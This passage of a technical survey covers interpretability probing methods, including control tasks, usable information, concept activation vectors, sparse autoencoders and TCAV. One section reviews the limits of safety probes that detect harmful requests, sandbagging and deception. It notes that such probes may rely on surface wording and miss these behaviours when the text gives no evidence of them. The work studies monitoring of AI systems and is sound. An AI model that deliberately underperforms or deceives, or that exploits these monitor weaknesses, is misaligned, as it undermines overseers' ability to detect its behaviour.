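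L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label),

where the sum covers every later label and p comes from the most recently trained probe. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe does well after a few examples and most labels are cheap. If it has to memorise, it needs many examples and the total is much larger.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a large probe with two hidden layers. Sending the roughly 950,000 labels without a model would take more than 5,000 kilobits.

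| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control tags (%) | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. Accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A second way of calculating the description length removes units that the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, it left the probe with hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

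Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. On another set of sentences, a probe for parts of speech was 97.8% accurate on the trained first layer and 95.7% accurate with random weights. Encoding the labels took 192 kilobits with the trained layer and 294 kilobits with random weights.

### Usable information

The other approach changes what counts as information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave the example of intercepted messages in code. In the standard theory, the messages contain as much information about the sender's plans before decryption as after it, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decode them. To anyone else they are useless until somebody has done the decoding. The definition therefore includes the observer's limits. Let V be the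 set of functions that the observer can use to predict Y from R. Then

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | R) that any f in V can achieve,

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R),

where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty that remains when the functions in V have to predict Y without R. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information and Pimentel and colleagues' conclusion follows. If V contains only linear probes, I_V is the amount of information that a linear probe can use, and computation can increase it.

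For example, suppose a layer in the block-tower network produces two numbers, one for local stability and one for global stability, each 1 for "stable" and 0 for "unstable". The probe must predict whether the tower is hard, meaning that the two numbers differ. If all four kinds of tower are equally common, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The two numbers determine whether the tower is hard, so the mutual information is also 1 bit. But no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear probe can do no better than give every tower a probability of one half, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Now suppose the next layer computes a single number that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. A linear probe can then get arbitrarily close to certainty, so the usable information becomes 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The mutual information hasn't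 changed, but the usable information has risen because the network now makes the comparison that the linear probe couldn't.

This seems a good answer to the objection. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that unique serial numbers for sentences would have as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT does, and nobody would say that the serial numbers represent grammar. But the result now depends on V. They regard the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network arranges the information, which needs some justification other than the probe's score. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still uses the same definition.

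Hewitt and colleagues also improved the comparison with a baseline. The usual method subtracts the baseline's score from the representation's, which can mislead when the two contain different parts of the answer. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives the example of a representation that encodes the part of speech only for words outside their usual role, such as "record" as a verb. A baseline that gives each word its most common tag labels 75% of the words in a sentence correctly, while the representation scores 25%. The difference of −50 points suggests that the representation adds nothing, although it covers exactly the cases that the baseline gets wrong.

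Conditional probing gives the probe the baseline B and the representation R together, and subtracts what it can do with B alone:

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Perf is the probe's score, and the zeros take the place of R. In the example, the probe gets everything right with both, so the result is 100 − 75 = 25 points.

Conditional probing helps settle how ELMo's layers compare, using layer 0 as the baseline. With ordinary subtraction, the first contextual layer had 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech beyond the baseline, and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, they had 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the first layer's lead came from information already in the word itself. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, part-of-speech information from context also lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. For names and sentiment, conditioning on the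 input did not change the trend across layers.

### Decodable but irrelevant to the task

These controls can show that a network makes a property easier to read, but not that it does so because the property helps with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any answer. They trained others on equally many pairs in mixed tenses, then probed both groups for whether a sentence's main verb was in the past or present tense.

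The probes detected tense equally well whether the network had been trained on the past tense alone or on mixed tenses. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.8% in the first case and 82.9% in the second, where guessing would give 50%. Results were similar when the probes tested whether the subject or object was singular or plural. The words that reveal each property didn't overlap between the probe's training and test data, so memorised words can't explain the result.

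The networks started with word vectors already trained on a large body of text, and much of the information came from these vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense in the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Probing a network with pretrained parts therefore partly measures the earlier training. But even with random vectors, varying tense during training made little difference. The two accuracies were 63.1% and 63.8%.

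An artificial task showed that the result did not depend on natural language. The networks had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, perhaps because they had less capacity. The networks were all tiny by current standards, so if capacity is the explanation, large language models should carry a great deal of information that a given task doesn't need.

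Hewitt replies that it can be worth knowing what is easy to extract from a network even if the network doesn't use it, since people often adapt one network to many tasks. That is reasonable for basic research, but such knowledge is less useful for explaining why a network gave a particular answer, which requires an intervention, such as erasing the property.

### Probes that rely on the text

For safety probes on language models, the most important control is often a simple classifier trained only on the words of the request. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious requests from harmless ones. On data similar to the training data, the probes were more than 98% accurate, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually above 95%. They then had GPT-4o make the malicious requests harmless but keep their form, so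 that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded these harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of questions in the malicious datasets.

A harder dataset can give a different result. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests, such as questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. On kinds of prompt left out of training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from another source, the probes' advantage shrank, with AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840 compared with 0.640, and they flagged 29% to 42%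 of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. These results suggest that the probes detect more than keywords but still respond partly to how harmful a request sounds.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. Guessing would give 0.5, so a score this low means that the remaining text led the probes to rank most harmless prompts above most malicious ones.

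Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2026) examined behaviours that are harder to find in a text, namely sycophancy, bias and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. When they removed the textual evidence of the behaviour, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. A 38-point loss would take a good detector from 0.90 to 0.52, which is close to chance.

Whether a probe's reliance on text is a fault depends on the probe's purpose. A language model computes all its activations from text, so in a broad sense every probe relies on text. A probe meant to filter harmful requests should respond to the text of the request, because that is where the harm is. Wang and colleagues' probes were faulty because they responded to the wrong aspect of the text. For sandbagging, the reason to look inside the model is that its text may not reveal the behavior. A probe that needs textual evidence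 would fail when there is none, and when there is some, a person or another model could read the text instead. The same concern applies to probes for deception.

A drop in AUROC after removing text is also weaker evidence of a shortcut than the bread question. Removing the text may also remove what the model was representing, in which case even a perfect probe would do worse. The bread question was no longer harmful, but the probes still flagged it, which is hard to explain without a shortcut.

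Some probes pass such tests. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B that predict what kind of capability a request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes were 79% accurate, against about 62% for two text-based classifiers. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies the control to a property of the model itself, whether a safety classifier has judged a text correctly. The text-only baseline is given the same text as the classifier but performs worse than the probe, which is evidence that the classifier's internal state contains extra information.

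The comparison is only as reliable as the test data. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word-based classifiers do well on some standard safety benchmarks mainly because the same keywords appear in the training and test data, and that they do much worse when the test data contains new keywords. Tsatsos therefore recommends testing every probe alongside a text-only classifier on at least one dataset not used to train the probe.

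## Matching human concepts to units and directions

People who inspect a network usually want to know which of several concepts it represents, and where. Schwalbe calls this search concept embedding analysis. The term covers any attempt to link a named concept to a vector or subspace in one chosen latent space, using a simple, global model that predicts the concept from the layer's activations. (A subspace is everything that several directions can reach in combination, as two directions reach every point on a sheet of paper.) "Simple" means that people can understand the model, or at least that it adds little complexity of its own. Linear probes are the standard example, but Schwalbe also includes the two-layer stethoscopes of the block-tower study. "Global" means that the same model applies to all inputs.

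A heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the answer, fails the second condition because each picture needs its own heatmap. An inspector can test the same concept vector for "foot" on every labelled picture, find the pictures on which it fails, and compare it with the vectors for other concepts.

### One filter, one concept

David Bau and colleagues' Network Dissection (2017) was an early supervised method and the basis for many later ones. It applies to convolutional networks, in which each filter scans the whole picture and produces a grid of numbers called an activation map. The researcher also needs pictures in which somebody has outlined the concepts. Bau's group assembled a collection called BRODEN, with more than 60,000 images and 1,197 labelled concepts, although only a little over half of these have outlines. The procedure for one filter is:

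1. Run all the images through the network and record the filter's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the outlines of every concept, and give the filter the label of the concept that matches best.

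The measure of a match is intersection over union. If M is the set of pixels that the filter marks in an image and L is the set inside the concept's outline, then

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|,

where both sums run over many images. Suppose a filter marks 10 pixels in a picture of a dog, the dog covers 12, and 6 pixels belong to both sets. The union is 10 + 12 − 6 = 16 pixels. In a second picture the dog covers 8 pixels and the filter marks none, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 8. The score is (6 + 0) / (16 + 8) = 0.25. A perfect match would score 1.

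The best-known result is that a network can learn concepts it was not trained to recognise. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) recounts that a network trained to recognise scenes had a unit for "airplane", apparently acquired while learning to recognise airfields and hangars. Many such units mattered for more than one kind of scene.

A filter marks only about 0.5% of all pixels, so if a concept covers 10% of them, the score can't be higher than about 0.05, however reliably the filter responds to the concept. For concepts that fill much of a picture, as colours often do, a low score is therefore weak evidence that the filter responds unreliably.

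### Combinations of filters

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued in *Net2Vec* that a layer must represent at least some concepts through combinations of filters, because it usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene. They also objected to judging filters by the images that activate them most, because this favours the filters that are easiest to interpret.

Their method keeps Bau's thresholds but gives every filter a weight. At each position in an image, it computes

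M = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ > Tₖ]),

where Aₖ is the activation of filter k, Tₖ is that filter's threshold, and the bracket is 1 if the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The position counts as part of the concept if M is above one half. The weights w₁, w₂, … are fitted separately for each concept and together form its concept vector.

A single filter is the special case in which all weights but one are zero, so a combination should nearly always fit the training images at least as well. The fair test is therefore on new images. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, combinations still beat single filters on new images on average, and did up to four times as well for some colours. The threshold probably explains part of that gain, since filters that each mark a different patch can together cover a large area. It can't explain all of it, because combinations also did better at deciding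 whether a concept appears anywhere in an image, a task for which Fong and Vedaldi used each filter's average activation and no threshold.

The number of filters needed to represent a concept depends on the kind of concept. When the task was to outline a concept in an image, performance in AlexNet's last convolutional layer peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Adding more filters then lowered performance for materials and parts, perhaps because the extra weights fitted chance patterns. Deciding whether a concept was present took about 15 filters for scenes and about 50 for most other categories.

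A single filter also often helped to encode several concepts. Network Dissection's scoring can hide this. The version that Fong and Vedaldi used sums only over images that contain the concept, so a "dog" filter's score does not drop if the filter responds to something else in images without dogs.

Concept vectors can be compared with one another, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = v·w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖).

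The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In some older language models, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Schwalbe reports similar behaviour in image networks, where related concepts tend to have similar vectors. Labels on single filters provide no comparable way to measure how closely two concepts are related.

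### Concept activation vectors

At about the same time, Been Kim and colleagues developed a related method that needs no outlines. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as striped things, and random pictures for contrast. The user then runs both sets through the network and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activations. The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in many dimensions. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the concept's examples.

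Kim's group used a support vector machine, which places the boundary to leave the widest gap between the two classes. For the four points in the earlier worked example, it gives the direction (1, 1), which lightly penalised logistic regression also approaches.

Anyone can easily define a new concept with a folder of pictures, but the definition also depends on the pictures used for contrast. If a user contrasts pictures of stripes with pictures of dots instead of random pictures, the result is a relative vector for what distinguishes stripes from dots. This vector may differ considerably from the one that distinguishes stripes from everything else.

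Kim's method fits a classifier to the whole activation map, with a separate weight for each filter at each position. This uses a lot of memory and doesn't show where in the picture the concept is. Later versions average each filter's map before fitting the classifier. Graziani and colleagues adapted the method to concepts that come in degrees by replacing the yes-or-no label with a measured quantity and the classifier with a least-squares fit. They applied it to medical images.

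According to Räz, Kim's group found that simple concepts such as colours were already easy to classify in early layers, while classifiers for more complex concepts such as gender did better in later layers. This fits the usual view that later layers of image networks build on simple features from earlier ones. The group's larger aim was to score how strongly a concept influences an output, which takes a further step beyond classifying the concept.

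### Finding concepts without labels

All these methods require somebody to choose the concepts first. ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, takes candidate concepts from the network instead. It cuts pictures into small segments, passes them through the network and groups those whose activations lie close together. Each group is a candidate concept, and the centre of the group is its vector. People then look at the segments in each group and decide what, if anything, they have in common, such as tyres or sky.

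Unlike the normal to a boundary, a group's centre is a concept vector that depends only on activations in the group. If all activations in a layer share a large common component, the centres for two unrelated concepts will look very similar. Using a contrast set would cancel that component out.

Sparse autoencoders are now the better-known method, especially for language models. Researchers turned to them because some neurons, the individual units in a layer, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues (2023) gave two examples in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles by Anthropic's interpretability researchers. One neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is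 superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If so, researchers need to recover these combinations instead of studying neurons individually.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, separately trained network that tries to do this. It turns an activation z into a much longer list h in which nearly all numbers are zero, then rebuilds the activation from that list:

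h = TopK(Wz + b), ẑ = Dh + c.

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make ẑ as close as possible to z. Each number in h is called a feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction in the latent space.

Suppose a layer produces two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) could be 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. If only one feature may be active, the autoencoder has to use the third. Researchers hope that a description using few features will usually match the concepts behind the activation. The autoencoder is trained only to rebuild activations from few features, so this match is not guaranteed. Researchers still have to name each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

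Real sparse autoencoders are far larger. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes one for GPT-4o that was trained on 136 billion tokens and had about 512,000 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that the results are hard to judge because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare them with.

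### Single neurons reconsidered

The case for abandoning neurons as units of analysis has recently weakened. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that Inception v1's later layers were hard to interpret because of flaws in the architecture, not superposition, and that researchers' weak tools made the problem worse. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Cammarata also reinterprets the neuron for cats and cars as a detector of V shapes, which appear in both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

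In a preliminary estimate, Cammarata found that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023. The new figure for that model is about 70%, from a sample of 500. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

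In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, an AI startup, tested the idea more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each. Using only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly lenient, because a vague description could also be enough to do this. In one of the more demanding tests, the agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

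Tigges and colleagues also found that the model needs few neurons at a time. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its specialised blocks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 other models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore have cleaner neurons, but explaining a single prediction means examining many more of them.

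### Which makes the best detector?

A researcher who wants to detect one concept can also train an ordinary probe on the network's raw activations. To test whether a sparse autoencoder improves on this, researchers run the activations through the autoencoder and fit logistic regression to its features instead. If the features match real concepts, the second probe should work better, especially when there are few labelled examples.

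The results have mostly been disappointing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that probes on sparse autoencoder features did not consistently beat ordinary baselines. Logistic regression on raw activations did as well, even on the case studies that had initially looked most promising. Averaging the features across a text, or taking their maximum, improved the probes, but an attention probe on raw activations removed most of that advantage. They also noted that earlier successes each rested on a single example and that the baselines varied in quality.

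Tillman and Mossing were more positive about probes on features. They tested GPT-4o on moderation, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews, and found that these probes beat probes on raw activations when there was no computing power for extra prompting. When there was, they recommended asking the model about the concept in the prompt and using an ordinary probe on the resulting activations. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Tillman and Mossing's raw probes pooled activations by taking the last token or the maximum instead of using a trained attention rule, and the pooling method may matter more than whether a probe uses features or raw activations.

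Anthropic's researchers had reached a similar position in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024. When they built classifiers for text about biological weapons, features helped in a few situations but added a lot of complexity, and raw activations were a strong baseline.

Smith and colleagues also found features fairly helpful for spotting spurious correlations in poor datasets. A raw probe's weights reveal little about what it has learned, but a heavily weighted feature that fires on question marks immediately suggests a problem with the examples.

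In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected single neurons using descriptions of what makes them fire, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. An inspector who has good labels should probably train a probe. Neurons and features are more useful to someone who has no labels yet, or who doesn't know which concept to look for.

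### What the choice of examples decides

Supervised methods can find only concepts that somebody has labelled. Räz compares Network Dissection's catalogue to what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called a bad lot, a limited set of explanations in which even the best may be false because the true one is missing. If the catalogue had no entry for V shapes, a filter that detects them would get the label "cat" or "car".

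Concepts that occur together cause a different problem. Suppose stripes add a vector a to a layer's activations, grass adds a vector b, and everything else averages out. If a share p₁ of the striped examples and a share p₀ of the random pictures contain grass, the difference of means is

w = a + (p₁ − p₀) b.

If most of the striped pictures show zebras, with p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.1, the vector for "striped" is stripes plus 0.8 times grass, and a plain lawn will score as partly striped. A classifier such as logistic regression can do better if there are enough striped pictures without grass. If every striped picture shows grass and no random picture does, no method can separate stripes from grass using these examples alone. The easy subset of the block towers has the same problem, since a vector fitted to those towers for local stability would work equally well for global stability.

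Building the concepts into the network doesn't fully solve this. In a concept bottleneck model, engineers train each unit in one layer to represent a named concept, and the rest of the network sees only that layer. These models can match the accuracy of ordinary ones and are less easily misled by backgrounds. But Schwalbe cites Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that, when concepts are correlated, the units can encode more than the concepts they are named after.

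Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. One example was whether a block tower is hard, which no linear probe could read from the two stability numbers. As another example, suppose a layer represents the direction of the light as a point on a circle, with north at (0, 1), east at (1, 0), south at (0, −1) and west at (−1, 0). The vector (0, 1) separates north from south but gives east and west the same score, and any other single vector confuses some other pair of directions. The concept takes up a two-dimensional subspace, which is why Schwalbe's definition allows for subspaces. A concept may also extend over several layers, which the definition doesn't cover because it starts from one chosen layer. As indirect evidence that this happens, Räz cites Yosinski and colleagues, who found that freezing only some of a run of middle layers and retraining the rest worked less well than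 freezing them all.

### Does the network have the concept?

Suppose a vector separates pictures of aeroplanes from all others almost perfectly. Whether the network has the concept of an aeroplane depends on what having a concept involves. Räz adopts a deliberately modest view, on which a concept is a kind of ability and requires no consciousness. He then distinguishes a concept's extension from its meaning, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege. The extension is everything that falls under the concept, in this case all aeroplanes. The meaning includes the concept's relations to other concepts, for instance that aeroplanes have wings and are kept in hangars.

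By this standard, Räz thinks networks learn something of meaning as well as extension, because they learn relations between concepts that nobody labelled. For example, a network that classifies animals may use the same representation of fur for cats and dogs, and the aeroplane unit contributed to recognising more than one kind of scene.

Räz questions how researchers identify the concept. They specify it through examples or recognise it in examples, but a set of examples is only part of the concept's extension, meaning everything the concept applies to, so many meanings fit the same set. A network that appears to detect aeroplanes may be detecting shiny tubes with horizontal bars, and the two interpretations will agree on nearly every photograph. Räz relates this to W. V. Quine's argument that observing what someone points at can never fully settle what their word refers to. Concept activation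 vectors help somewhat, because users can choose examples as varied as they like, but they still define the concept by its instances.

As a remedy, Räz proposes combining methods and using synthetic pictures, which can separate properties that normally occur together. In the case of the cat-and-car neuron, "cats and cars" and "V shapes" both fit the original pictures but imply different responses to new ones. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. This is good evidence against the "cats and cars" reading, but it doesn't prove the "V shapes" reading, since another description might also fit all these cases.

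How broadly to define a single concept is also partly a matter of choice. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", and counts this as one concept with offshoots. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's essay sets too loose a standard for a single meaning and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. Tigges and colleagues agree that the number of concepts a neuron represents depends on what one regards as a single concept. They therefore classify neurons mainly by what they do in the network, tracing what drives each neuron and how later parts of the network use its output.

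Looking at how a neuron affects the output can settle some cases that examples of its inputs can't. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Judged by its inputs alone, it looks like an arbitrary mixture, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the shared name. Across the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

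Nanda also worries that researchers may understand the main thing a neuron does but miss what it contributes in combination with others. This matters to someone checking a network for rare but dangerous behaviour.

For the block towers, the relations that make up the concept's meaning are clear enough to test. In a tower of two blocks, local and global stability are the same because nothing rests on the upper block. In taller towers they can differ. A network that had the concept of local stability in Räz's sense would represent that relation too, so its answer should follow the local-stability direction for two blocks and depart from it for three or more. A direction that separates the labelled pictures could pass every accuracy test even if the network's answer did not follow this pattern.

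## Sensitivity tests for a concept's influence

A vector can separate labelled pictures perfectly even if the network's answer doesn't depend on the concept. One low-compute way to look for this dependence is to calculate how fast the answer would change if an activation moved slightly along the vector. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) turned this calculation into a test called "testing with concept activation vectors" (TCAV), which works on a trained network without retraining it.

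### From derivatives to a score

An image classifier computes a number for every class, called a logit, and answers with the class whose logit is highest. Write decₖ(z) for the logit of class k that the rest of the network computes from an activation z. For an input x with this activation, the sensitivity of class k to a concept with vector w is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [decₖ(z + εw) − decₖ(z)] / ε = ∇decₖ(z) · w.

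The gradient ∇decₖ(z) lists how fast the logit changes with each number in the activation. If the class is "zebra" and the concept is "striped", a positive S(x) means that a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for that picture. The gradient usually differs from one picture to the next, so Kim's group calculated S(x) for many pictures of the class and reported the share for which it was positive:

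TCAV score = (inputs of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all inputs of class k).

Suppose a layer produces two numbers, the concept vector is (2, 1), and five pictures of a class have the gradients in the table. The last column shows the results of the same calculation after rotating the vector slightly.

| Gradient | S(x) with w = (2, 1) | S(x) with w = (1.8, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.8 |
| (1, −1.9) | 0.1 | −0.1 |
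| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| TCAV score | 3/5 | 2/5 |

The two vectors are only about 2.5 degrees apart, but the score falls from 60% to 40% because one derivative near zero changes sign. The score counts that derivative of 0.1 as much as the derivative of 2. Kim and colleagues noted that a measure could take size into account, but they used only the sign because it makes the result easy to interpret for a whole class.

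### Testing against chance

Any two sets of pictures produce some vector, even two random sets. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues fitted the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random contrast pictures each time. They used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to correct for multiple testing. The baseline is 0.5 because a vector fitted to two random sets is equally likely to point either way, and reversing it turns a score of p into 1 − p. The test removed some misleading results, such as a high score for "dotted" on zebras in one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet.

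However, passing the test is fairly weak evidence. The concept pictures stay the same in every run, so even a fixed set of random pictures could pass if its chance quirks pull the vector in a consistent direction. Comparing the concept's scores with those of many random vectors should help, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) used this version of the test. More runs also let a t-test detect smaller departures from 0.5, so a significant result doesn't mean that the concept has much influence.

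### An example from eye medicine

On GoogLeNet and Inception v3, many of the results were expected, such as red being important for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others suggested biases in the training pictures. For example, "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". None of these concepts was a class in either network.

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The levels run from 0, no disease, to 4, the most severe. Doctors grade by looking for particular signs, such as tiny aneurysms or scars from laser treatment. For level 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For level 1, a type of aneurysm more common at level 2 also scored fairly high. The network often graded level-1 patients as level 2, and the doctor they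 consulted said she would like to tell it to give this sign less weight at level 1.

This shows how an expert could use the scores to examine a network, but it doesn't fully explain the error. A positive derivative for level 1 means that more of this sign would raise the level-1 logit, which on its own would make the network more likely to predict "level 1". To explain why it predicted "level 2", one would also have to show that the same change raises the level-2 logit by more. Nobody knew what this network relied on, unlike in the group's test with captioned pictures.

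### Why more data may not steady the score

TCAV scores can change from run to run. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) explained why by keeping the concept examples fixed and varying the number N of random contrast examples. For several ways of fitting the vector, they proved that its variance, summed over its components, falls roughly as 1/N, so using ten times as many random examples cuts the variance to about a tenth. The variance of the derivative for any single input falls at the same rate. They confirmed this on models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text.

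The variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then leveled off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this largely to "borderline points", inputs whose derivative is at or near zero, like the second picture in the table. No matter how precise the vector becomes, the remaining noise can still flip the sign of the derivative at these points.

A simple model shows how close to zero a derivative has to be for this to matter. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, treat the measured derivative for one input as its true value μ plus normally distributed noise with variance σ²/N. The chance that it comes out positive is then

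P(S > 0) = Φ(√N · μ/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If μ is exactly zero, the sign is a coin flip for every N. If μ/σ is 0.05, the sign is positive 69% of the time with 100 examples, 84% with 400 and 98% with 1,600. The sign therefore does settle unless the concept is exactly neutral, but it can take a very large number of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau mostly used between 10 and 300, so part of the plateau they observed may come from derivatives that are small but not zero.

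They recommend dividing the random examples among several modest-sized runs and averaging the scores. With s independent runs, the variance of the average falls as 1/s. For other uses that need a precise vector, such as steering, they recommend a single large sample instead.

### Replacing the sign with a smooth function

Schnoor and colleagues object to splitting the sample, because each run then computes a noisier vector from fewer examples. With μ/σ = 0.05 and 400 examples, one run gives an expected score of 0.84 for that input, while four runs of 100 give 0.69. The average of the four varies less but is closer to 0.5, which makes the concept look more neutral than it is.

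Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses all the examples to fit one vector and replaces the yes-or-no count for each example with Φ(αS(x)). A large positive derivative still counts as almost 1 and a large negative one as almost 0, but a derivative near zero counts as about one half. When the vector turns in the worked example, the score with α = 1 falls only from 0.535 to 0.527, while the ordinary score falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A very small α makes every score close to 0.5, and a very large α reproduces ordinary TCAV.

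Schnoor's group derived two values of α from the noise model. One gives the same expected score as averaging s runs, with roughly a third less variance. The other, α = √N/σ, makes Φ(αS(x)) the probability that the true derivative is positive, given the measured one and no prior reason to expect either sign. The noise differs between inputs, so in practice they divide each derivative by its own estimated standard deviation.

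They tested both on photographs of birds, using ten attributes and ten species, and refitted the vectors 250 times in each setting. The version that matches the average of several runs had the lowest variance of the four methods compared, and smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts. Smoothing therefore seems more useful for making the numbers reproducible than for changing the conclusions. It also can't correct a vector that represents the wrong thing. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a vector fitted to pictures of all species may partly represent the species. When Schnoor and colleagues balanced the pictures within species, the share of positive derivatives sometimes changed considerably.

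### Disagreement between layers

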